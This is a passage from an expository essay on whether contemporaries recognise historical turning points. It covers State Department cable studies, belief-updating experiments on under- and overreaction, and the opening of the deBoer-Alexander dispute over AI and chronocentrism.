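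Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, shows that someone can misjudge the chance of an upheaval and still prepare for it. In 1935 he called war "as remote as the Millennium", and in early 1939 he still doubted it would come. But in autumn 1936 he secretly had officials draw up a war plan, as an ordinary precaution against an emergency he thought would never happen.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

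*1914 and 2020* (Ferguson, 2020) compared the outbreak of the First World War with the arrival of COVID-19. Investors took similarly long to react to each. China locked down the city of Wuhan on January 23, 2020, yet the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, closed at a record high 27 days later, on February 19. It then fell by about a third in less than five weeks.

Investors and politicians must have known about the virus, but they misjudged how large the outbreak would be or how long it would last. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30, when it knew of fewer than a hundred cases outside China. On February 25 Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warned Americans to expect the virus to spread in their communities and severely disrupt their lives. Two days later President Donald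 Trump said that it would disappear one day, "like a miracle". On April 22 Vice President Mike Pence still suggested that the epidemic might be largely over by summer.

Recent experience made the smaller forecast seem reasonable. The related disease SARS had killed fewer than 800 people in 2003 before health workers stopped it, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than officials had feared. But a plot of cases outside China in late February would have shown rapid growth, so exponential growth bias probably played a part too.

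Whether investors were wrong depends on what they were forecasting. Share prices reflect companies' expected profits over many years, and by August 18 the S&P 500 had passed its February record, helped by enormous government spending. A shareholder who ignored the pandemic would have lost no money by then, but ignoring it when deciding whether to visit an elderly parent in March could have led to the parent's death.

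### Lucretius and Newton

The turning points discussed so far lasted weeks or decades. People sometimes cite two much older arguments, about the overall pattern of human progress, as proof that even brilliant thinkers underrate their own age.

The Roman poet Lucretius, writing in the first century BC, asked why poets had recorded nothing before the Trojan War and the legendary war against Thebes if the world had always existed. In the prose translation *Munro's Lucretius Book V*, he concludes that "the nature of the world is new". That would also explain why musicians had invented new tunes "only yesterday" and why shipbuilders were still making improvements. He anticipated the objection that earlier civilisations might have died in fires, earthquakes or floods. He answered that a world so vulnerable to disaster must eventually be destroyed completely, and so must also have had a beginning.

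Isaac Newton gave a similar argument in old age. The Newton Project has published notes by John Conduitt, who had married Newton's niece, of a conversation on March 7, 1725. Newton thought that people had not lived on the earth for long, because they had discovered writing, long ships, printing and the compass needle within recorded history. He also thought the earth showed marks of past ruin that a flood alone could not have caused. He guessed that the great comet of 1680 would fall into the sun and make it hot enough to burn up all life on earth, perhaps after five or six more orbits, which he put at about 574 years each, or roughly three thousand years in all. When Conduitt asked how people could have repopulated the earth after an earlier disaster of this kind, Newton replied that it would have taken a creator.

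Lucretius and Newton both noticed that many important inventions were recent, and both explained this without supposing that progress was speeding up. If humanity is young, or has had to start again, many inventions will be recent at any early stage. A reader could conclude that neither man saw anything exceptional in the progress of his own time.

The texts support only part of that reading. The inventions Newton cited span several thousand years, and he used them to estimate the age of humankind, so he was not judging the 1720s. Conduitt wrote that Newton called his ideas about the comet a conjecture and "would affirm nothing". Lucretius thought that his own age had just discovered the true philosophy and that he was the first to put it into Latin, which is closer to chronocentrism than to modesty. He also told his reader they might soon see everything shaken to pieces by earthquakes, though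 he hoped not.

It is also unclear how much more progress Lucretius expected. In Munro's version some arts "are receiving their last polish", which suggests that they were nearly finished. The verse translation at Poetry in Translation describes every kind of art improving, at different rates, and doesn't suggest an end. If Lucretius expected little further progress, he was wrong, but that reading depends on one translator's choice of words.

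Newton's argument shows how easily an ordinary explanation can fit an extraordinary trend. A steam engine had been pumping water out of a mine in the English Midlands since 1712, and under his argument it would have been one more recent invention by a young species. But the same list of inventions is just as likely if progress is accelerating, so he could not have known from the list alone which explanation was true.

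### Turning points that people recognised at once

People have sometimes judged the importance of an event correctly within days. When the Bastille fell in July 1789, the British politician Charles James Fox called it by far the greatest event in the history of the world, and by far the best. Edmund Burke hated the revolution, but in 1790 he called it "the most astonishing that has hitherto happened in the world". Their agreement is stronger evidence of its importance because they had opposite reasons to exaggerate. Both may still have ranked it too high, since neither could compare it with later events.

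When President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, he told Americans that scientists had harnessed the basic power of the universe. Almost nobody afterwards treated the bomb as just another weapon. The number of immediate deaths can't explain this. According to Ferguson, the firestorm in Dresden six months earlier had killed about as many people, around 35,000. The difference was that a single aircraft had done it with a single bomb. People were worse at predicting what would come next. Many expected either a world government or another atomic war within a few years.

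Both events were sudden and public, and each had an obvious beginning, like a violent earthquake. The growth of cotton manufacturing had none of these features, and a virus spreading from a few dozen cases has them only late, so these two are more like steadily worsening rain.

Some stories of people recognizing a turning point as it happened are hard to trust. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wrote that after the battle of Valmy in 1792, where the French stopped an invading army, he told his companions that a new era in world history had begun that day. He published this thirty years later, when the outcome of the wars was known.

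### Dismissals that never happened

Writers have also made up examples of people failing to see change coming. The most popular is about Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, who supposedly said in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented. No one has found a record of him saying it, and a similar joke appeared in the humour magazine *Punch* that year. In 1902 Duell predicted that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look insignificant. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, did write in 1843 that the pace of invention seemed to foretell a time when human improvement must end. But he meant this as a rhetorical way to stress how fast invention was advancing, and his report expected more inventions to come.

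Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is said to have predicted in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but there is no record of this. The most likely source is his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told shareholders in 1953 that the company had expected orders for five machines on a sales trip and got eighteen. That forecast covered only one model on one trip, and the company learned almost immediately that it was wrong.

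Louis XVI wrote "Rien" ("nothing") in his diary for July 14, 1789, the day the Bastille fell. But he used the diary largely to record his hunting, and the word meant that he had killed nothing that day. News of the Bastille reached him at Versailles only late that night, so he could not have recorded it earlier.

These stories survive because readers enjoy seeing experts be wrong. That is probably partly why Rutherford's remark lost its qualification and Bell's lost its first half.

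### Why anecdotes cannot give a rate

Even if every anecdote were accurate, together they would not show how often people miss turning points. People remember Bell's address because Darwin's theory succeeded. Presidents of learned societies have given hundreds of annual reviews, and a great many must have correctly described a quiet year.

Suppose there were 200 such addresses, five of them given after a year that contained a great discovery. The presidents call the year unremarkable in 196 addresses, including four of those five. They missed 80 percent of the great discoveries, yet 192 of their 196 dismissals, or 98 percent, were correct. A collection of famous mistakes would include only the four misses, so readers couldn't work out either percentage from it.

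The percentage of dismissals that prove right, nearly 100% in this example, is useful for deciding whether to believe an expert who dismisses a new development. Whether people would recognise a great change while living through it depends instead on the percentage of great changes they miss.

Hindsight also affects which events appear on lists of missed turning points. Historians call 1914 a turning point because the war spread. If Austria-Hungary and Serbia had settled their quarrel in July, the calm investors would have been right, and only specialists would know about the crisis today. A fairer comparison would include investors who stayed calm during the Moroccan crises, but the usual lists include only those of 1914. These lists also leave out people like Szilard, who saw something coming but didn't publish it.

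A proper test must choose events without knowing how they turned out and record what people at the time thought of all of them, important or not. Archives make this possible because officials write down their opinions every day. One study ran such a test on US State Department cables to examine the philosopher Arthur Danto's claim that nobody can know an event's historical significance at the time.

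## How well do contemporaries judge historical importance overall?

In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), Arthur Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens, including what people are thinking, and immediately writes it all down. Danto argued that even this complete and accurate chronicle would leave out much of what we want from history.

A chronicler in 1618 could describe how rebels in Prague threw the emperor's officials out of a window, but could not write "The Thirty Years War began in 1618," because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto called this a narrative sentence, one that describes an event by referring to later ones. Much of what we mean by an event's significance depends on later events in the same way, so nobody can know it at the time.

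*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy paper, accepts this argument but sees little practical importance in it, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. It also describes a different way of missing significance. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley without noticing the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them, because they did not have the idea that would have made sense of the evidence. Better ideas could have helped Darwin at the time, unlike the chronicler, who had no way of knowing how long the war would last.

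Danto's argument rules out certainty but not good guesses. A shrewd observer in 1618 might have thought a long war quite likely. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who told Das for *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict* that the thesis of Danto's book had stunned him, wanted to use evidence to find out how good such guesses usually are. He got the chance to do so when he met Matthew Connelly, a historian with access to a very large archive.

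### Two million cables

In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) describe an ideal experiment in which one team of experts rates every event as it happens, including trivial ones, and another team rates the same events by the same rules decades later. Since that would take a lifetime, the researchers looked for records that approximated this design.

They used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its posts abroad exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most concerned routine business, such as officials' travel and embassy parties.

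The researchers estimated how important each cable seemed at the time from the labels diplomats had attached to it. The label "Cherokee" meant that the president or secretary of state should see the cable. Other labels showed how secret or urgent it was, or marked it as administrative. Two historians read hundreds of cables, chose 22 such labels and gave each a positive or negative weight. A cable's score was the sum of its labels' weights.

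To measure the judgment of later historians, the researchers used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's official collection of documents, which department historians compile decades after the events. By law the collection must be thorough and accurate. It included 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand, and the researchers treated these as the historic ones.

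The diplomats clearly had some idea of what would matter. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned events such as the Iranian Revolution, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. The top-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to be published later than the lowest-scoring ones. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) calls this a weak link, but the average cable had only a 0.09 percent chance of publication, so the difference is about 45 times the average.

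### What the diplomats caught and missed in 1979

The researchers reported detailed results for the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which 168 were historic. They turned scores into yes-or-no judgements by flagging every cable above a cutoff, which they chose to best balance false alarms and misses. They did the same with a computer model they had trained on the earlier years. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the counts above them.

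| 1979 cables | Diplomats' score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Share of the historic cables flagged | 10% | 16% |
| Share of the flagged cables that were historic | 2% | 14% |
| Bayes factor of a flag | 43 | 299 |

The diplomats' score flagged 770 cables, 4.6 times as many as the 168 that historians published. Of those flags, 753 were false alarms, and the score missed 151 of the published cables. These diplomats therefore fit both the view that people exaggerate the importance of their own time and the view that people overlook great events.

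This happened even though a flag was good evidence. About 10 percent of historic cables had one, compared with 0.23 percent of ordinary cables, which gives the Bayes factor of 43. A flag raised the chance that a cable was historic from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 45, while the absence of a flag lowered it only to about 1 in 2,100.

Most flags were false because historic cables were so rare. In 1979 there were more than 1,900 ordinary cables for every historic one. Had there been only 50, a flag with the same Bayes factor would have been right 46 percent of the time. Risi and colleagues found that the share of correct flags fell steeply when they tested the score on samples with more and more ordinary cables.

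Connelly told Scientific American that he thinks "there's a kind of narcissism of the present". He may be right, but the 4.6 figure is poor evidence for it, because it depends on where the researchers put the cutoff. If they had flagged exactly 168 cables, as many as the historians published, each false alarm would have meant one missed historic cable, so the two errors would have been equally common. Even diplomats who correctly judged how often historic events occur would have made both errors, unless they could also tell which cables were historic.

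### A chronicler made of software

Danto's claim applies to any observer, even a very well-informed one, so the researchers built the best chronicler they could. They gave a machine-learning program the labels, other details such as sender and date, and the subjects it could detect in the text. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978, telling it which ones the historians had published. Then they had it judge the cables from 1979.

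The program found 27 of the 168 historic cables, while the diplomats' score found 17. The program also raised fewer than a quarter as many false alarms, but it still missed 84 percent of the historic cables. The two had only three hits in common, so together they found 41.

The diplomats and the program differed because they relied on different clues. The diplomats' worst false alarms were nearly always secret, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. A cable's secrecy shows how much trouble a leak would cause, not how important it is. The program gave more weight to subject matter, such as political negotiations and military strategy. It ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03 percent, although diplomats had distributed it widely with no mark of urgency.

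One of its worst misses was a short, unclassified cable about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable looked like a routine personnel matter, and no other cable in the published volumes for those years resembled it. Historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights. This is close to Danto's point, because the cable's significance depended on what happened to gay rights later.

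The researchers also estimated how a program tuned to miss fewer historic cables would perform. According to Scientific American, it could discard 96 percent of all cables and keep 80 percent of the historic ones. For a year like 1979, that would mean flagging about 13,000 cables to catch about 134 historic ones, so 99 flags in 100 would be false alarms. A historian with a few months to read them might accept that, but a secretary of state reading cables as they arrived could not.

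Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". Their results show that importance was hard to predict from these cables, but the program had far less information than Danto's chronicler. It had no access to Soviet archives or to the plans of the Iranian opposition, and someone with that information might have done much better. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difficulty came from the unsettled future and how much from missing information about the present.

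### How fair was the test?

The diplomats labelled cables to get them to the right people quickly and keep them from everyone else, not to predict their historical importance. A diplomat who marked a cable urgent meant that it mattered that week. The researchers inferred what the diplomats thought important from these labels, using weights that they admit were subjective. The diplomats might have done better if they had been trying to predict what historians would publish.

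Publication is an imperfect measure of importance too. An important negotiation could produce dozens of cables, of which the historians would print only a few. When the researchers read all 200 cables that the program had flagged, they found that 83 of the 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as the hits. Counting those 83 as correct would raise the program's success rate from 14 percent to 55 percent. The researchers closely examined only 25 of the diplomats' 753 false alarms, so the diplomats' 2 percent is probably too low as well, by an unknown amount. The historians also could not have read all two million cables. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the selection reflected the subjective judgement of a few people. If a second team of historians would have published a different set, that would limit how accurately anyone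 in 1979 could have predicted the selection.

A miss in the study also doesn't always mean that an official failed to recognise an important event. An embassy official in Tehran might have known he was watching a revolution without knowing which of his cables about it would end up in a book, and the study counts that as a miss. But a slow change may never be the subject of any cable, so the archive probably leaves out the kind of development that people are most likely to overlook, such as the growth of cotton manufacturing in the 1790s.

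The study also covers a single decade. It tests whether people can pick out the important events within their own time, and someone who does that badly might still judge correctly that the whole period is exceptional. Judgments about whole centuries are harder to test because there are few centuries to compare.

### Newspapers, laws and the fall of the Shah

Diplomats' attention at the time seems to have been a better guide to the largest events than to the middling ones. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) looked for bursts of traffic on particular subjects in the State Department cables. The two biggest bursts, about visas and transportation, merely reflected how diplomats had used subject labels. The next biggest matched well-known events, but the match got worse further down the list. Some of the smaller bursts were about episodes that historians have hardly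 studied, such as a 1975 United Nations debate over who should command foreign troops in South Korea.

Newspapers show a similar mismatch. *Event Flow* (Wevers, Kostkan and Nielbo, 2021) measured how the mix of subjects on the front pages of ten Dutch newspapers changed before and after about sixty events between 1950 and 1995. The moon landing drew attention both before and afterward. But the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster of 1986 and an attempted coup in Ethiopia in 1960 left no clear trace, while some events no longer remembered as important did change the news. The researchers chose events from historical knowledge and Wikipedia, which made misses easier to find than false alarms. One big story could also hide another, as when the Chilean earthquake of May 1960 struck while a summit of world leaders was filling the front pages.

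For American laws, contemporaries and historians come much closer to agreeing on how many were important. *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994* (Clinton and Lapinski 2006) collects lists of notable laws, some compiled when Congress passed them and others with hindsight. The political scientist David Mayhew made one list of each kind for the decades after 1946. His contemporary sources named 216 of 16,933 laws (about 1.3 percent), and his later sources named 197 of 15,878 (about 1.2 percent). For the period from 1881 to the mid-1940s, another scholar, Peterson, found 213 notable laws in contemporary sources and 144 in later ones, out of the same 20,220.

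Contemporaries named between one and about one and a half times as many laws as later judges did, well below the 4.6 times in the cable study. The totals don't show whether they named the same laws, but they suggest that apparent exaggeration depends on how many items a rater can choose. A newspaper's review of a session of Congress has space for only a few laws, while a diplomat can mark any number of cables urgent. Later judges also disagree about how many laws deserve a place. One reference book on landmark laws lists 16 out of 21,741, and another lists 739 out of 37,767.

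Researchers have studied the fall of the Shah of Iran in early 1979 more closely than any other event in the cables. Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021), in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, found that American officials in Iran reported the protests but did not at first stress how serious they were. They noticed the event but underrated its scale, as many people did with COVID-19 in February 2020.

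Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, found no build-up of unusual cables about Iran or Afghanistan before the shocks of 1979, which included the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. They used a language model to turn the meaning of each cable into a list of numbers, then looked for cables that differed sharply from others sent within the same 90 days. If warnings had accumulated and been ignored, these outliers should have become more common as 1979 approached. They were instead slightly more common in the first half of the period, from 1973 to the mid-1970s.

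The overall content of the cables did shift more often as the crises approached, especially for Afghanistan, but the shifts were not much larger than in earlier years. The method is crude, and one of the strongest outliers was about exports of dried apricots. An analyst in 1978 would also have had other sources. Even so, if unusual cables are about as common in quiet years as before an upheaval, receiving one is almost no evidence that an upheaval is coming (a Bayes factor of about 1). The outliers from Iran included reports of student unrest in 1973 and 1976 that read much like the early reports of the revolution, though the first came nearly six years before the Shah fell.

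## When do people underreact to change, and when do they overreact?

In the late 1980s, Xerox managers saw Japanese chipmakers turning to an X-ray manufacturing method, took this for a fundamental shift in the industry, and moved company resources to match. Years later the shift had still not come. A decade earlier, managers at the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, and the company lost its lead in the American market as a result. Massey and Wu (2005) tell both stories in *Detecting Regime Shifts* but warn against reading much into them, because it is seldom clear in real cases how strong the evidence was at the time. In a laboratory, researchers can set how often things change and how reliable the signs of change are, then calculate exactly how far each sign should move a person's opinion.

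### Balls from a changing urn

Massey and Wu had University of Chicago students watch a computer draw coloured balls. Each round began with a "red" urn, which held mostly red balls. Before every draw, there was a fixed chance that the computer would switch, for the rest of the round, to a "blue" urn with the proportions reversed. The students saw the balls but not which urn they came from. After each of the ten balls in a round of the first experiment, they estimated the probability that the switch had already happened. They earned more for accurate answers.

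The students always knew the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2 to 20 percent and determined how stable the setting was. They also knew the mix of colours in the urns, which was 60:40, 75:25 or 90:10 and determined how reliable a single ball was as evidence. With a 60:40 mix, a blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one, so its Bayes factor is 1.5. With a 90:10 mix, its Bayes factor is 9.

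Suppose the chance of a switch is 2 percent, the mix is 60:40 and the first ball is blue. In 1,000 rounds with these settings, the computer will switch before the first draw in 20 and draw a blue ball in 12 of those. In the other 980 it is still using the red urn, which will produce 392 blue balls. So 12 of the 404 blue balls come from the blue urn, and the chance that the computer has switched is 3 percent. If the chance of a switch is 20 percent and the mix is 90:10, the blue urn produces 180 blue balls and the red urn 80, so the right answer is 69 percent. After a second blue ball, the right answers are 7 percent in the first setting and 96 percent in the second. A student who says "30 percent" after the first blue ball in both settings gives ten times the right answer in the first and less than half of it in the second.

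Forty students took part in the first experiment, and they underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. In the least stable setting with the most reliable balls, a blue ball typically raised their estimate by 12 percentage points instead of 23. In the most stable setting with the least reliable balls, it raised their estimate by 2 points instead of 6. The shortfall was much larger in the unstable setting, as Massey and Wu had predicted, but in both settings the students raised their estimates only about half as much as they should have, or less.

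The second experiment gives better evidence. Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls for which the right final answer was always close to 40, 50 or 60 percent, whatever the setting. For example, the right answer is about 41 percent for three red balls followed by three blue ones, with a 5 percent chance of a switch and a 60:40 mix. It is also about 41 percent for red, red, blue, red, blue, red, with a 15 percent chance of a switch and an 80:20 mix. Students gave higher answers when the balls suggested a change but the setting did not, as in the first sequence, than when the setting suggested a change but the balls did not. Carelessness alone would have produced similar errors in both cases. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons between settings went the predicted way.

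In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the blue urn became the more likely source. In the most stable setting, where the balls' colours were the least reliable evidence of the urn, they first predicted blue when the chance that the computer had switched urns was only 11 percent on average. In the least stable setting, where the colours were the most reliable evidence, they waited until it was 90 percent. Both figures probably exaggerate the students' error. In the least stable setting, one blue ball raises the chance from about 20 percent to more than 75, so even a perfect predictor would never start predicting blue at exactly 50 percent. In the most stable setting, the mix was 60:40, so the red urn produces plenty of blue balls, and a student may have occasionally guessed blue without believing that the urn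 had changed.

The experiments suggest that people are most likely to overreact when change is rare and its signs are unreliable, and most likely to underreact when change is common and its signs are reliable. The experiments do not show which error is more common overall, because that depended on the task. Students who gave probabilities mostly underreacted, while students who predicted colours changed their predictions 42 percent more often than they should have.

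### System neglect

Massey and Wu call the cause system neglect. People react mainly to the signal, in this case the colour of the ball, because it is in front of them. They give too little weight to the two numbers that describe the system that produced it, which are how reliable the signal is and how often change occurs.

The idea builds on work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who separated the strength of evidence from its weight. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 percent of the time or 30 percent of the time. Four heads in five tosses looks like more convincing evidence for 70 percent than 32 heads in 60, because the proportion is higher. But the support for 70 percent depends on how many more heads there are than tails, three in the first case and four in the second. The Bayes factors are about 13 and 30, so the less striking result is better evidence.

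George Wu later returned to the urns with two neuroscientists in Taiwan. Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, a paper with the same main title as the earlier one, gave the task to 30 people in a brain scanner. They then estimated what numbers each person seemed to be using in place of the real ones. These are the averages:

| | Real value | Value people acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch before each draw | 1% | 3.7% |
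| | 5% | 5.2% |
| | 10% | 6.5% |
| Bayes factor of a blue ball | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| | 3 | 2.3 |
| | 9 | 3.5 |

People's estimates rose with the true values, but by too little. A tenfold difference in how often change occurs became less than a twofold difference in their estimates. Someone who used these averages would put the chance of a change at 7 percent after a first blue ball in the most stable and least reliable setting, when the right answer is 1.5 percent. They would put it at 20 percent in the least stable and most reliable setting, when the right answer is 50 percent.

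In the scans, sensitivity to the chance of a switch showed up in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead whose activity also followed people's stated beliefs about change. Sensitivity to reliability showed up in a network of frontal and parietal areas that responded to the strength of the evidence. People who were more sensitive to one were no more likely to be sensitive to the other. Another 60 people did control tasks, which helped rule out other causes of the brain activity, such as pressing buttons. The scans suggest where these judgements happen, but not why people compress the range.

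The journal eLife's assessment, published with the paper, points out that other habits could produce the same answers. People might drift towards the average of all the settings they see during the experiment, or understand the odds but report them badly. In the first case, system neglect would partly result from showing people many settings in quick succession.

In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) largely avoided that problem by giving each of 240 students a single setting for all 20 rounds. The pattern was somewhat weaker than in 2005 but still clear. In 43 of 48 comparisons between settings, students underreacted more when change was more likely or the balls were more reliable.

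That study mainly tested whether practice helps. After every round, the computer showed the students whether and when the switch had happened. They earned $11.05 on average, while perfect calculation would have earned $12.95 and answering "50 percent" every time would have earned $8. Only 131 of the 240 students improved over the 20 rounds, which is close to what chance would produce. In the last four rounds, 40 of the 48 comparisons still went the predicted way.

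Most of the learning happened where the mix was 90:10, which Li and colleagues attribute to more consistent feedback. When balls are reliable, the reaction that would have worked best in one round also works well in the next, but when they are unreliable it may do badly, and a student who learns from it gets worse. They compare learning from unreliable balls to learning the speed of the greens on a golf course where every green is different.

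### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer a broader explanation. People often know which way a piece of news should move their opinion but not how far. Few voters could say, for instance, how much a good poll improves a candidate's chances. If people know that their estimate is rough, they will adjust it towards a moderate value, and so infer too much from weak evidence (overinference) and too little from strong evidence (underinference). This adjustment is a sensible response to uncertainty, so the error is a bias only by comparison with someone who knows exactly how strong the evidence is.

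Augenblick and colleagues measure the strength of evidence, S, by the natural logarithm of its Bayes factor, so that worthless evidence has a strength of zero. On average, people act as if the strength were

kS<sup>β</sup>

where k and β are numbers to estimate from their answers. A person who judges every strength correctly has a k and a β of 1. A person with a β of 0 treats all evidence as equally strong. In the model, β falls as people's sense of the strength gets rougher.

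To test this, they showed 500 people one card from one of two decks, which contained different proportions of spades and diamonds, and asked which deck it had come from. The Bayes factors ranged from 1.02 to 20. The estimates were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β, which imply the following:

| True Bayes factor | Bayes factor people acted on |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 |
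| 20 | 7.6 |

This helps explain why most earlier experiments of this kind found that people infer too little. In the comparable studies, no single signal had a Bayes factor below 1.5, so they had not tested the weak signals that produce the strongest overinference. A second card experiment, in which the decks were not always equally likely at the start, gave a k of 0.89 and a β of 0.61. The effect was stronger in people whose answers were more erratic and in those with less practice, as the model predicts.

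Problems about cards and proportions can feel like a mathematics exam, so the economists also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each shot in an imaginary game. They took the correct answers from a calculator based on past games. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, and fans gave it about 1.6 times the weight it deserved. They gave a fourth-quarter basket less than two-thirds of the weight it deserved. In this experiment, k was 0.40 and β was 0.41. Overinference turned into underinference at a Bayes factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.8 in the first card experiment. So there seems to be no fixed strength of evidence that people weigh correctly, and the theory doesn't explain where the middling value comes from.

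#### Betting and share prices

In real markets nobody knows the right probability, so the economists needed another test. If someone updates correctly, the movement in their beliefs should, on average, equal the reduction in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus itself. If the market's probability that a team will win goes from 50 percent to 53 and back to 50, the movement is 0.0018 but uncertainty hasn't fallen. A market is overreacting if its movement regularly exceeds its reduction in uncertainty.

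They applied the test to more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events. Early in games, when news is weak, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Late in games, when news is strong, they generally moved too little. For each extra unit of uncertainty that disappeared, movement should have risen by 1 unit, but it rose by between 0.81 in basketball and 0.95 in ice hockey. For options on the S&P 500, whose prices imply probabilities for the share index's level on a given date, the figure was 0.68, or 0.73 after adjusting for investors' dislike of risk. Option prices moved too much until about ten trading days before that date and then generally too little.

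These figures fit the same pattern, but they are not estimates of β, because the economists could not observe how strong each piece of news was and used the time remaining as a stand-in. Other errors, such as neglecting the prior, can also make prices move too much. Still, the pattern appeared among experienced people with money at stake, which makes it less likely to be an artifact of laboratory experiments.

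### Judging what is happening and forecasting what comes next

People react differently to the same evidence depending on the question they are asked, so the strength of the evidence cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) told participants about an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with a lot of random variation. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good and, in another part of the experiment, forecast the next month's growth.

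Estimating the chance that the firm is good and forecasting its growth should produce the same number, because a firm with a 70 percent chance of being good has an expected growth of 70. But participants underreacted in 61 percent of their judgments about the firm and overreacted in 24 percent. When they forecast growth, they underreacted in 40 percent of their answers and overreacted in 54 percent.

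Participants took different shortcuts in the two tasks. When they judged the firm, 30 percent of answers repeated the probability they had started with. When they made forecasts, 20 percent of answers were exactly 100 or 0, as if one month had settled the matter, and another 12 percent repeated the growth figure they had just seen. Showing participants their own judgement of the firm while they made the forecast hardly helped, but they overreacted less when asked about growth in an earlier month instead of a future one.

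This fits the difference between the first and third urn experiments, where students who judged the urn mostly underreacted and students who predicted the next ball mostly overreacted. It fits professional economists less well, since their growth forecasts change too slowly. Augenblick and colleagues note a possible reason, which is that in many studies, people forecasting a quantity overreact less the longer its changes tend to last, and often underreact when changes are close to permanent.

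### From urns to eras

None of these researchers asked anyone to judge an era, so applying their results to history is an extrapolation. If it holds, the same insensitivity to the strength of evidence would lead people to overestimate how unusual ordinary eras are and underestimate how unusual exceptional ones are. They would treat both weak and strong signs of a turning point as moderate. This would cause false alarms in ordinary eras, when turning points are rare and most signs of one are weak, and lead people to miss turning points in exceptional eras, when the signs are strong.

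Suppose someone starts with Karnofsky's prior of one in fifty for a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in any given century, and misjudges evidence as the card players did. Thirty separate hints of a transition, each with a Bayes factor of 1.05, should raise the probability to about 8 percent, but this person would reach about 23. A single discovery with a Bayes factor of 20 should raise the same prior to 29 percent, but they would reach only 13. They would respond more to the hints than to the discovery, although the discovery is over four times as strong as the hints combined.

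The example probably exaggerates how misleading ordinary eras are. Hints in an ordinary era point both ways, so someone who overreacts to them would swing between excitement and boredom, as bettors do early in a game, instead of growing steadily more convinced. People in the card experiment also reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, which would reduce the effect of the thirty hints.

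The theory also assumes that people know which way the evidence points, and in history they often don't. Observers in England in the 1810s could see industry growing but not whether the growth would last, so they had reason to stay close to their initial opinion. In the model, people who are unsure of the direction generally react too little, which would make them more likely to miss a change even when the evidence is strong.

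Practice is unlikely to correct either error when people judge their own era. The students who learned most had reliable signals, and the computer showed every student the correct answer after each round. Someone judging their own century has only one attempt and usually doesn't live to see historians agree on the answer.

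## How do the two sides of the AI debate accuse each other of bias?

Both sides of the AI debate readily accuse each other of bias, though no experiment has tested how people judge whole eras. Doubters say that believers exaggerate the importance of their own time, and believers say that doubters are ignoring warning signs, like people who stay seated as a room fills with smoke.

### The Temporal Copernican Principle

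In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer accused many people of what amounts to chronocentrism. His main target was the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to bring enormous change soon, but he also named Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander.

DeBoer noted that modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and assumed, to be cautious, that they would last another 50,000. He argued that a person who lives to 100 sees so little of those 300,000 years that living through the most important period would be a great coincidence. Cosmologists make a similar assumption, the Copernican principle, that we do not observe the universe from a privileged place. DeBoer wanted commentators to treat claims about their own time with "extreme skepticism". He accepted that an era can be special, but asked for extraordinary evidence.

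He also suggested that so many people think otherwise because they want to be important, and so want their times to be important too. He disputed their charts of economic growth, which shoot upwards after 1800 but are drawn on a scale that hides the slowdown since about 1970. He thought that sanitation, electricity and the other advances of 1830 to 1970 mattered far more than the iPhone.

Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024). He pointed out that 100 years is 0.033 percent of 300,000, not 0.33 percent as deBoer wrote, though the correction helps deBoer's case. His main objection was that deBoer had assumed that great events are equally likely in every year. That is true of asteroid strikes, but new weapons and inventions depend on how many people are alive and how much they already know, so they were much more likely in the twentieth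 century than in any century of the Stone Age.

| What the event depends on | Example | Chance that it falls in a present-day lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The passing of time | The largest asteroid strike in human history | 0.03% |
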